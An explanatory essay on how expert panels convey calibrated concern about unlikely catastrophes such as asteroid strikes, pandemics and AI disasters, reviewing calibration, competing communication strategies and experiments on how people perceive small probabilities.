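# How expert panels convey calibrated concern about low-probability catastrophes

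## What a calibrated warning about an unlikely catastrophe has to do

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about possible harms among experts, officials and the public. It is especially difficult for tail risks, which are outcomes that specialists judge unlikely but extremely harmful. Examples include asteroid strikes and very severe pandemics, and many specialists would add disasters caused by advanced AI. Governments and scientific bodies often refer these risks to an expert panel, a group of specialists convened to issue a joint assessment. A panel that finds a catastrophe unlikely but possible has to get people to take it seriously without making it sound likely.

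On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest figure it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025). A strike could have badly damaged a local region. New observations soon brought the probability close to zero, but what should a person who heard the warning on 18 February have believed, felt and done?

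### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, distinguishes in its instructions to authors between likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. It grades confidence from "very low" to "very high" and warns against reading those grades as probabilities.

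The asteroid figure came from orbital mechanics. About 3% of the paths still compatible with the telescope data ended in a collision. A panel might arrive at the same figure by averaging its members' hunches about a technology that nobody has built yet. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the confidence is very different. Under the IPCC rules, authors may leave confidence unstated only when it is high or very high, so a reader who knows the rules will take a bare "3%" as well founded, but most readers don't know them.

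A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of many events given a 3% chance, for example, about 3 in 100 occur. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome provides very little evidence of it. Suppose three astronomers put the chance of an asteroid strike at 0.3%, 3% and 30%, and the asteroid misses. They gave a miss probabilities of 99.7%, 97% and 70%, so the miss favors the 0.3% forecast over the 3% forecast by a factor of only 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03, and the 3% forecast over the 30% forecast by a factor of about 1.4.

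A strike would be stronger evidence, favoring the 30% forecast over the 3% forecast by ten to one. It still would not refute the 3% forecast, because events given a calibrated 3% chance happen three times in a hundred. By the same arithmetic, a strike would favor a crank who had said it was certain over all three astronomers.

A hundred forecasts of an unlikely harm reveal little about whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who says 3% in a hundred independent cases has nearly a 5% chance of seeing no harm at all (0.97 multiplied by itself a hundred times is 0.048). A forecaster who says 3% when the true rate is 1% has about an 8% chance of seeing three or more harms, which would make 3% look right or even too low. A thousand forecasts are usually enough to distinguish the two, since the first forecaster would see around 30 harms and the second around 10. Rarer events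 require more forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) used simulations of 2,000 to 20,000 cases, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake, to test how often a scoring method could tell rival forecasts apart. No panel on global catastrophes will ever have a record that long.

People still judge panels on single outcomes. They call a warning a false alarm if the harm does not occur, and they call a statement of safety false reassurance if it does. Calibrated warnings of a 3% chance of harm would therefore be called false alarms 97% of the time.

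The public also tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which distorts its judgement in a different way. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When the researchers counted only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. A forecaster whom the public judges only after catastrophes therefore does well by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that such a forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating as long as no catastrophe occurs, since nobody checks the forecasts.

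Experts can face legal consequences themselves. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Lerch and colleagues cite the case as an example of attention fixed on the extreme event.

### Why an improbable harm can deserve money

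The usual argument for preparing for an unlikely catastrophe is based on expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. If an asteroid has a 3% chance of striking and would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss, meaning the average over many such situations, is $300 million. A $50 million programme of observation and evacuation planning that would prevent half the damage saves $150 million on average, so it is worth the money. Yet 97 times in 100 the asteroid misses and the programme looks wasteful in hindsight.

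In *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), the risk consultant Peter Sandman compares a technology that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people with one that is certain to kill ten. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but Sandman says nobody thinks this way. Ordinary people conclude that the first technology will probably kill no one and just might kill ten million, and the expected toll plays no part in their reasoning.

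A one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths gives an expected toll of ten, but that figure leaves out part of the harm, because ten million deaths at once could break the institutions a society needs in order to recover. The IPCC guidance calls for reporting on the tails of a distribution because unlikely outcomes can matter greatly when they are large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. The expected toll is also only as reliable as the probability behind it. If the chance might really be one in ten thousand, the expected toll rises from ten to a thousand. Multiplying probability by harm shows why unlikely catastrophes shouldn't be ignored, but it isn't enough to set a budget when confidence is low.

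### How a warning can fail

The most common fear among people who issue warnings is that the audience will treat a small probability as zero. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes people who ignored official warnings before Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and names unrealistic optimism, the belief that one is personally less exposed than others, as one cause. In a chapter of the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), the psychologist Julie Downs suggests another possible cause, which is that warnings, such as the label "harmful if swallowed" on a fishing lure, have become so common that each one loses force.

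The opposite error is alarmism, in which a message makes harm seem more likely or more certain than the evidence supports. A communicator can make this error without exaggerating, because merely mentioning a very small risk sometimes leads people to overestimate it, as Noel Brewer notes in the same guide.

Fatalism is the belief that nobody can avert the harm. Efficacy is the opposite belief, that an available action works and that one can take it. Fatalism can look like dismissal because people do nothing in both cases, and Sandman thinks it also contributes to dismissal, since a person who feels hopeless can use the low probability as a reason not to get involved. Explaining the probability is the remedy for people who think the danger is zero, but those who think it unstoppable need to hear what can be done.

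A panel can also lose its audience's trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is the audience's response to a source, from trustworthiness, which depends on the source's competence and honesty and which the audience has to judge. A careful panel may lose trust because an event it gave a 3% chance happened, and a careless one may keep it through luck. The US National Research Council's 1989 report *Improving Risk Communication* lists what damages credibility: advocacy that goes beyond a careful reading of the facts, a reputation for deceit, earlier statements that do not fit the present one, self-serving framing, contradiction by other credible sources, and apparent incompetence. A panel controls most of these, but not whether other experts disagree with it in public.

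A warning can be dismissed, sound alarmist or look evasive, and fixing one of these problems can cause another. Describing the damage vividly makes the warning harder to dismiss but more likely to sound alarmist. If the panel then hurries to calm people, it may look evasive. Sandman compares probability and magnitude to the two seats of a seesaw, and says that ambivalent listeners take whichever seat the speaker leaves empty. His main example is a US rule that made factories work out their worst possible accident and tell their neighbours about it. When managers insisted that the accident was very unlikely, neighbours usually insisted on how terrible it would be. If managers instead dwelt on how many people it could kill, someone soon asked whether it wasn't really unlikely, and the room calmed down. This is a consultant's account of meetings rather than a controlled comparison, and Sandman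 expects the effect to be short-lived. But if he is even partly right, a panel cannot predict how people will react to its warning just from knowing that the text is accurate.

Advice on protective action has a similar side effect. The European Health Psychology Society's *Evidence Summary Risk Communication* (2024) recommends following any risk message with concrete steps people can take and strengthening their belief that they can carry them out, which should reduce fatalism. But Sandman also cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies in which hearing about emergency plans calmed those factory neighbours and lowered their estimates of the accident's likelihood. This was an improvement for neighbours who had overestimated the danger, but it would have led an audience that already believed the correct 3% to underestimate it.

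### From evidence to headline

Panels differ in their procedures, but most statements pass through roughly the same stages, and meaning can drop out at each.

A government or other sponsor first gives the panel a mandate that sets its question. A panel can correctly answer a question about what will probably happen without mentioning an unlikely catastrophe, and if asked for the worst that could happen, it may describe that outcome at length without giving a probability.

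Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups reviewing evidence tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that their estimates stay too close to earlier published values. They suggest that each member write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. Otherwise, a member who thinks the risk is 10% may move towards colleagues' estimate of 1%, and the final range will hide the disagreement. Experts also tend to underestimate the chance that their whole model of the system is wrong, which matters most for events that have never happened.

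Next the panel negotiates its wording. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers anything from 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. The asteroid's 3% would count as "very unlikely", but so would 9% or one in a million. The guidance recommends giving a number or a range where the evidence allows one. It also cites research suggesting that readers interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome is, so "very unlikely" may not convey the same probability for a catastrophe as for a rainy weekend. To let readers check the judgement, the guidance calls for a "traceable account", a written explanation of the evidence and agreement behind each finding, but this account stays in the full report, which few people open.

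Approving a warning involves people with other responsibilities. The National Academies observe that legal duties and fear of liability shape what an organisation will publish, and that the groups keenest to communicate about a risk are often those with the most at stake in the decision. Lawyers and scientists may also insist on precision that makes the text accurate but unreadable. The National Academies' report recommends outside review of the assessment and, where feasible, the message. It also advises showing drafts to outsiders, who may spot distortions that the drafters missed.

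The panel has to condense its findings again for the press launch. The European Space Agency's estimate of 2024 YR4's impact probability peaked at 2.8%, slightly below NASA's. At that point, ESA (2025) published the number with an explanation that a rise was expected as astronomers narrowed down the orbit, so the context was available to reporters.

Reporters then choose what comes first. Scientific American opened with a "city killer"–sized asteroid and called it the most threatening ever forecast, then said that the prospect of catastrophe was slim, at one in 32. AFP (2025) also led with the destruction of a city and the asteroid's record threat, then quoted experts who saw no need for alarm. Both reports were accurate and included the probability, but they shifted the emphasis, so a reader who stopped at the first clause would have learned about the damage and little about the odds. The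 National Academies caution against blaming journalists for this, since the trouble is often that scientists and journalists don't understand each other's constraints.

### Three tests of success

Whether a warning has worked depends on what the panel wanted from it. The panel may want its audience to know roughly how likely the catastrophe is and what harm it would do, with some sense of how firm the evidence is. It may also want people's concern to match the size of the risk, or want them to do something that helps, given their position.

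The National Academies consider risk communication successful if it raises understanding and leaves people satisfied that they are adequately informed, even if they still disagree about what to do. They reject the idea that success means persuading the audience.

*Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) offers a practical check on the concern a message produces. People who face a larger hazard should see it as greater, or be readier to act, than people who face a smaller one. The paper illustrates this check with leaflet-style messages about radon gas in homes.

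People told that an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting Earth should worry more than people told 0.001% and less than people told 30%. If they all worry equally, the warning has conveyed that an impact is frightening but not how likely it is. This test doesn't require deciding how much worry is correct, so it can be used even where people's values differ.

Research often combines these tests. *Reviews on common objectives and evaluation indicators for risk communication activities* (Sato, Honda and colleagues, 2020) examined 292 studies published between 2011 and 2017, most of them medical. Decisions and behaviour were an objective or measure in 61%, risk perception and concern in 44%, and knowledge in 39%; many studies used more than one. Only 8% looked at trust and 2% at psychological distress. The review's category "change in risk perception and concern alleviation" combines what people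 believe with how they feel, and "alleviation" fits only audiences who worry too much, while a panel on tail risks may well face people who worry too little. Later experiments have made finer distinctions. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), for example, measured understanding, emotion and trust separately.

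Practitioners also mix their aims. In interviews for *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, 22 government communicators mentioned educating the public, 13 influencing action, nine managing emotions and five promoting legitimacy and trust. Individuals often named several aims. Behaviour may dominate the research partly because it is convenient to study. In a talk reported in AIHA's *Frequencies and Fact Boxes*, Alexandra Freeman of Cambridge's Winton Centre noted that persuasion is easier to measure than informing, because a researcher can check whether people acted as intended.

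The results can conflict. Someone who wrongly believes that the asteroid has a 50% chance of striking may campaign for better telescopes, and the warning would count as a success in a study that measured only behaviour. Someone else may understand the 3% and do nothing, which is not necessarily a failure. Brewer argues in the FDA guide that changing behaviour is a proper goal only when the communicator knows the best course of action. In February 2025, the best course depended on the audience. Astronomers needed to book telescope time, and civil protection agencies could begin to plan. Private citizens could do little except follow the news, because any impact was almost eight years away and its location was unknown.

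## Four views of how experts should speak

People who advise experts on communicating low-probability catastrophes disagree about what a panel should say. Some want it to state what it knows and doesn't know and leave the conclusions to the audience. Others want its members to say plainly that they are worried, because they think the public usually ignores unlikely disasters. Advocates of restraint believe that talk of catastrophe drives people away, and would rather the panel discuss harms closer to everyday life. Organisers of citizen forums doubt that any announcement is enough and want people to be able to question the experts.

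### Full openness

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Cambridge group that included the statistician David Spiegelhalter published *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), which advises scientists to help people understand what is known and then let them make up their own minds. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists the five rules. Experts should inform people without trying to persuade them, and be balanced without giving weak positions the same standing as strong ones. They should also disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and prepare people for misinformation they are likely to meet.

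*Five rules for evidence communication* advises experts to give numbers, with or without words, and to frame them both positively and negatively. An astronomer following this advice in February 2025 would have given the 97% chance of a miss along with the 3% chance of a strike. The paper also advises experts who don't know something to say so, and to add what they will do to find out and by when.

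The group's main reason is trust, which it says depends on a source's honesty and good intentions as well as its expertise. An audience that notices an expert steering it has grounds to doubt that expert's honesty and intentions. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) observe in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that many experts hide their uncertainty because they fear how people will react. Two members of the team think this fear is misplaced. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Anne Marthe van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when experts present rough estimates as exact, and Sander van der Linden says that "people can handle the truth".

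Openness requires more than publishing the figures. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes the strategies that risk experts relied on in turn over twenty years. They began by getting the numbers right and handing them over. Later they tried explaining the numbers, comparing the risk with others that people already accepted, pointing out benefits, being polite, and eventually treating the public as partners. Fischhoff thinks each step builds on the earlier ones. Experts who hand over raw numbers often look out of touch, and suspicious readers adjust the figures up or down to correct for the bias they expect.

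Fischhoff also wants experts to choose which facts to emphasize. He cites work by Merz, who modelled patients' decisions about carotid artery surgery and found that only a few of the possible side effects would change the best choice in practice. Fischhoff concludes that doctors should hide nothing but should focus on making sure patients understand those few.

Fischhoff argues against steering because how worried to be depends partly on values. Experts and the public can agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is, possibly because the public gives more weight to its potential for catastrophe. Scientists can study how large the catastrophe might be, but he considers the weight it deserves a matter of public policy, so a panel that tells people how worried to be makes part of that choice for them.

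One objection is that no wording is neutral. In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Sandman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a drug that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. When the researchers described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, 78% chose the gamble. People kept these preferences even after seeing both versions, so giving both frames may not remove the effect, but it does stop communicators from picking the frame that produces the answer they want.

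### Forceful warning

In *Precaution Advocacy*, Sandman uses the title phrase to mean alerting people who are too calm about a serious danger. When he and Neil Weinstein began working on radon, a gas that collects in buildings and can cause cancer, officials feared the public would panic. The two researchers told them apathy would be the bigger problem, and set out to learn how to persuade people to test their homes.

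Sandman advises communicators to describe the damage from a tail risk as vividly as they like but to be honest about the low probability and the uncertainty. They don't need to exaggerate the odds, because even an unlikely harm can justify precautions. A warning that admitted the harm was improbable also remains credible if nothing happens. Sandman contrasts this approach with that of the Club of Rome, a think tank that lost credibility when its doomsday predictions of the 1970s did not come true, and with that of the US intelligence agencies that were confident about Iraqi weapons.

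He also believes that people forgive a false alarm more readily than a false reassurance, much as they tolerate false smoke alarms. He is generalising from consulting work, and he allows for exceptions when a warning seems deliberately misleading or heeding it was very burdensome. He points out that organisations whose job is to warn face strong pressure to overstate the worst case and little pressure to understate it. A panel that sees itself mainly as a source of warnings would face the same pressure.

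Sandman's advice is harder to follow when a panel addresses a whole country, because the audience includes both ambivalent and determinedly apathetic people. He tells people who want to warn others to dramatise the worst case, but his seesaw principle implies that ambivalent listeners will worry more if the speaker stresses how unlikely that case is. He says the principle doesn't apply to determinedly apathetic people, so they may need the drama.

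The climate scientist James Hansen suspects that scientists fear the immediate embarrassment of a false alarm more than the distant consequences of staying quiet. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalls a lawyer asking him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that unchecked emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a metre this century. He could not name one on the spot, although scientists had privately told him they were deeply concerned about the ice sheets. He also recalls that after John Mercer suggested in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, colleagues who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority. Hansen believes that cautious scientists also found it easier to get funding.

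His clearest example involves the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The panel left out rapid changes in ice flow because it could not evaluate them, and it said so, but many journalists still reported that the predicted rise had shrunk. A panel can therefore give false reassurance by putting a number on the part of a danger it understands and only mentioning the rest.

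Hansen concedes that he could not prove scientists were holding back. The best evidence he offers is a reporter's account of a conference in the late 1980s, where participants said most of them would probably endorse greenhouse warming in a secret ballot but were reluctant to say so to Congress. But silence can also reflect ignorance. Richard Alley, a lead author of the 2007 IPCC report, said he and his colleagues had refused to extrapolate the ice loss because they didn't know enough.

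Hansen considered a rise of several metres nearly certain if emissions went unchecked, so he disagreed with the panel's central forecast as well as its treatment of tail risks. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) are more than 99% confident that the climate is substantially more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC's best estimate. An outsider cannot tell from such confidence whether a dissenter is ahead of his colleagues or overconfident. Hansen accepted that the IPCC had to be cautious because it needs broad agreement. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate assessment in plain language.

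Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the idea that AI is a tail risk. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human extinction is likely if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods. Pascal's wager justifies a bet on a tiny chance by the size of the prize, and Yudkowsky has objected to comparisons with it on the grounds that high stakes do not make a probability low.

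In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people who share the worry to say so loudly and often, even if they work in AI policy. He believes listeners notice embarrassment and take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. Other specialists put the chance of catastrophe far lower. A panel that believed the chance was 3% but spoke as though disaster were likely would be alarmist. But Soares's advice to state one's real judgement applies at any probability.

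### Restraint and concrete harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that saying so doesn't mobilise the public. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They note that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

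They say this is partly because reminders of death can make people defensive and lead them to reject the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI feels unrealistic to them. They engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The team therefore recommends starting with jobs and children, which did best in its own message test, while extinction came last. Campaigners could then use public pressure to win safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

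The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, is an apparent counterexample to this argument because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the obstacle is unfamiliarity more than the scale of the harm. A panel on pandemics could then cite past outbreaks, but a panel on AI takeover would have no precedent to cite.

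The team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to messages about AI. It also accepts that its political strategy could fail, for example if age limits on chatbots satisfied the public and pressure for broader rules faded.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, regardless of how common the harm is, although they recognise that such stories lead people to overestimate its frequency. That may suit a campaign, but it conflicts with a panel's duty to be calibrated. A panel also cannot answer a question about extinction by talking about jobs.

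Critics of alarming climate essays have made a similar argument about how distant the risk feels. An essay in the science magazine Undark (2019) argued that people worry less about risks that don't feel personally threatening, and noted that even people alarmed about climate change are not especially alarmed for themselves. Climate Communications' *The Psychology of Climate Change* lists five barriers to engagement identified by the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes. The first is that many people think climate change will happen later, to others, far away.

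Restraint is often combined with the advice to speak with one voice, though Trippenbach and colleagues do not ask for this. The advice comes from crisis communication, and Sandman remarks in AIHA's *Effective Communication About Risk to People* that nearly every list of guidelines in that field includes it. Its supporters argue that open disagreement can hide how much experts agree on. Fischhoff notes that people used to confident experts may mistake a frank statement of uncertainty for evasion, or decide that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. Sandman instead advises his clients to let differences of opinion show.

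### Deliberation

A deliberative forum is a meeting in which ordinary citizens get balanced information, question experts and discuss the issue before giving their views. Its advocates think that even a well-written announcement relies on guesses about what people want to know. Someone who hears that an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting Earth may want to ask who would order an evacuation, or whether a nuclear explosion in space would be safe.

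In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the organisers of two NASA forums held in 2014 explain what they hoped to gain. Mahmud Farooque coordinates ECAST, a network of universities, museums and think tanks that runs such meetings. ECAST told NASA that citizens could contribute perspectives and values that would help it plan its missions. Jason Kessler, then a NASA programme executive, recalls that the agency was used to having the answers or being responsible for finding them, and that he had to persuade colleagues to offer questions instead. NASA's planetary defence officer, Lindley Johnson, could not remember talking directly with the public at any other time in his 40 years of government service.

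Fischhoff came to a similar conclusion about climate science. He says scientists need to learn what decisions people face as well as tell them what research has found. He thinks climate researchers were too ready to assume that the facts needed no explanation. He adds that research stressing how little people understand can make listening to them seem less worthwhile.

A forum reaches about a hundred people at a time, and everyone else still gets the warning from the news. Farooque answers that the conversations also suggested how to explain the subject to a wider public. The sponsor's influence is another weakness. Kessler's team kept the discussion to how NASA might capture an asteroid and avoided the question, controversial at the time, of whether it should. ECAST had earlier found that officials welcomed public views but had no obvious place for them in their decision procedures.

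### Common ground

None of these writers recommends telling people that an unlikely catastrophe is impossible, or claiming more certainty than the experts have. Sandman's advice is closer to the Cambridge group's than their styles suggest. *Full Disclosure* (2011), a column on Sandman's website, gives eight reasons for revealing small but frightening risks, even when a company wants a town to accept a chemical factory or a doctor wants parents to vaccinate their children against polio. It argues that candour is often the most effective policy as well as the most ethical. *Talking about Worst Case Scenarios* (Sandman, 1999) also suggests discussing scenarios at several levels of probability, which fits the Cambridge group's advice to be open about the range of possible outcomes.

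They also agree that a warning should relate to the audience's situation, although they mean different things by this. Fischhoff wants to identify the facts that would change someone's decision, while Trippenbach and colleagues look for harms that people already care about. Sandman would give people something to do. He also expects communication to go both ways, and advises organisations to start talking to the public before their emergency plans are finished so that the public can improve them.

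Some of the remaining disagreement comes from having different audiences in mind. Sandman's advice on warning is for people who are too calm, and he gives different advice for those who are already upset.

### The questions that divide them

The views also rest on factual claims that could turn out to be wrong.

| Question | View at risk | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people grasp very small probabilities? | Full openness | People given well-explained chances of 0.1%, 3% and 30% end up equally worried |
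| Does admitting uncertainty or disagreement cost experts trust? | Full openness | Trust falls sharply and stays low after experts admit either |
| | Speaking with one voice | Trust holds up when experts disagree openly, or falls further when people discover a hidden disagreement |
| Do warnings of catastrophe produce action, panic or fatalism? | Forceful warning | Vivid warnings that state the low probability make people less willing to act than calm ones do, or convince them that disaster is likely |
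| | Restraint | Warnings of extinction move people to act as much as messages about jobs or children do |
| Do people forgive false alarms? | Forceful warning | People become much less willing to heed the next warning |
| Does discussion improve judgement? | Deliberation | People who only read the balanced material judge as well as those who also question experts |

Researchers make opposite assumptions about how openness about uncertainty affects trust. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites World Health Organization guidelines that describe it as a way to build public confidence, and researchers who think it can make people distrust science.

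The views differ on what a warning is for, so a result can count against one view but have little bearing on another. A finding that extinction warnings don't lead people to sign petitions would matter to a campaign that wanted signatures, but less to Blastland and colleagues, who want people to understand the evidence.

No communication experiment can show whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI catastrophe is likely. If the evidence supported a much lower probability, their message would not be calibrated, even if it moved every audience.

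## Whether people grasp very small probabilities

Publishing a panel's numbers helps only if people react differently to 3% than to 0.003%. Psychologists and economists have studied this mainly by asking what people would pay to avoid a small chance of a loss. Because the experimenter sets the odds, they know the expected loss and can measure how far people's answers differ from it.

### Ignoring a risk or overpaying to avoid it

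In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), students bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), a draft report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the procedure. Each group of eight students saw the 100 red and white chips that went into a bag. Drawing a white chip earned everyone $1, and drawing a red one cost anyone without insurance $4. In each round, the four highest bidders got a policy and paid the fifth-highest bid. Because the winners did not pay their own bids, students had no reason to bid more or less than the insurance was worth to them.

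When the bag held 20 or more red chips, the average bid was close to the expected loss. With a single red chip, the expected loss was 4 cents and the average bid was about two and a half times that, but hardly any bids were near that average. More than a quarter were zero, and the rest clustered well above 4 cents. The researchers call this two-peaked pattern a bimodal response.

A second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept its probability at 1%. The most common bid was about $1, against an expected loss of 40 cents, and the next most common was zero. McClelland and colleagues report that this split persisted over 50 rounds. In sessions of more than 100 rounds, students who usually bought insurance often went broke.

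The 1987 report suggests how the two groups arise. People face too many small risks to weigh each one, so they first decide whether a risk deserves any attention, and many dismiss it. Those who do consider it start from the full loss and adjust downwards, but stop too soon. If p is the probability and L the loss, the report's formula for their average bid is

bid = pL + b(L − pL)

where b is the share of the distance from the full loss to the expected loss that they fail to cover. The data put b at only 2.3%. With a 20% chance of losing $4, the expected loss is 80 cents and the shortfall adds 7 cents, which hardly matters. With a 1% chance the expected loss is 4 cents and the shortfall adds 9, so the bid is more than three times too high.

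Recent draws also affected the bids, although the odds stayed the same. In ten rounds with a 1% chance of a red chip, none came up, and the share of students bidding for insurance rose from 60% to 80%, apparently because they thought a red chip was due. In longer series, bids drifted down during runs of white chips and up after a red one. A public that has gone decades without a severe pandemic could similarly believe that one is due or that the risk has fallen.

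The same split appeared outside the laboratory, among people living near a landfill in Monterey Park, California. One group rated its danger about as low as the sweetener saccharin's, and another rated it close to that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. House prices fell further in neighbourhoods with more worried residents. Monitoring had found no significant risk, but the researchers concede that, without the known odds of the laboratory's bag of chips, nobody could be sure the worried group was wrong.

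Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found a similar division in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small chances of loss. When they left the probability ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance, and the rest offered more. People's level of worry then mattered much more to their offers than their estimate of the chance of loss. A panel that admits its estimate is uncertain may therefore lead some people to take seriously a risk they would have ignored, while making others more worried than they already were.

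Industry, like the public, can dismiss unlikely risks. *High Stakes Decision Making* compares how some communities played down the risk from proposed nuclear waste sites with how the chemical industry viewed its own risks before the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India.

Some experiments did not find the split. McClelland and colleagues discuss work by Colin Camerer and Howard Kunreuther in which insurance prices stayed near the expected loss even at low probabilities. The participants in that work were business students who already knew about expected value, so training may help. An experiment by Andrea Morone and a co-author found that most people were averse to risk, and did not find a probability below which they stopped caring. The two-peaked pattern is common, but nobody has established a cut-off that a panel could use to predict who will ignore its warning.

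### When the outcome is frightening

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. His main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee.

Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The expected losses were 20 cents and $19.80, so people overpaid at 1% but still responded strongly to the probability. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If these payments equaled the expected loss,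 a shock would be as bad as losing $700 in the first case and about $10 in the second.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students a question closer to real policy, which was how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read that the risk was one in a million and others that it was one in 100,000, and half of each group also read a gruesome description of the disease. Without the gruesome description, the tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. With it, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase.

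That difference fits the theory but was not statistically significant, and the answer sheet made a tenfold rise almost impossible to detect. A group that averaged $133 for the smaller risk would have had to average $1,330 for the larger, but the top option was "$800 or more". The experiment is weak evidence that vivid language makes people less sensitive to probability. The electric shock result is much stronger evidence, but it compared 1% with near certainty, so it cannot show how people distinguish one small chance from another.

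Probabilities can also affect people's decisions more than their feelings. Sunstein describes a study in which the prices people would pay for risky investments followed the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry barely did. People could therefore understand a panel's number and make sensible decisions with it, yet remain just as anxious.

Sunstein concludes that a government that wants people to worry more about a real danger should draw attention to the worst case instead of the statistics. To calm people about a remote danger, it may do better to change the subject. Both tactics exploit probability neglect, and a panel that used either would stop trying to convey how likely the harm is. Sunstein also cites work by the economist Kip Viscusi, who gave people a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from industry and the other from government. People treated the higher estimate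 as more informative whichever source it came from. A panel that publishes a range of 0.3% to 10% should expect some readers to remember the 10%.

### Telling one tiny chance from another

Even without strong emotion, people have trouble telling very small chances apart. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, separate groups who read 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million were willing to pay about the same for insurance. The same was true of groups who read 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

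The formula from the chip auctions would predict this. For a loss of $1,000, it gives a bid of $24.50 at 1 in 650 and $23.00 at 1 in 10 million, because the failure to adjust far enough adds much more to the bid than the expected loss does. This extends the formula far below 1%, the lowest probability tested in the auctions, but the two sets of results are consistent.

Most people have no sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot or a little. Hsee calls the ease with which people can judge a figure its evaluability. Seeing two figures side by side improves it, but only up to a point. In a British study of serious road injuries that Sunstein cites, people who considered risk reductions of 4 in 100,000 and 12 in 100,000 together would pay only 20% more for the larger reduction, though it was three times as big.

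Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. They recommend comparison scenarios that have known probabilities and evoke people's own feelings of risk. Their experiments used deaths in car accidents. Someone with a sense of how dangerous driving is can then judge whether a chemical plant is more or less dangerous.

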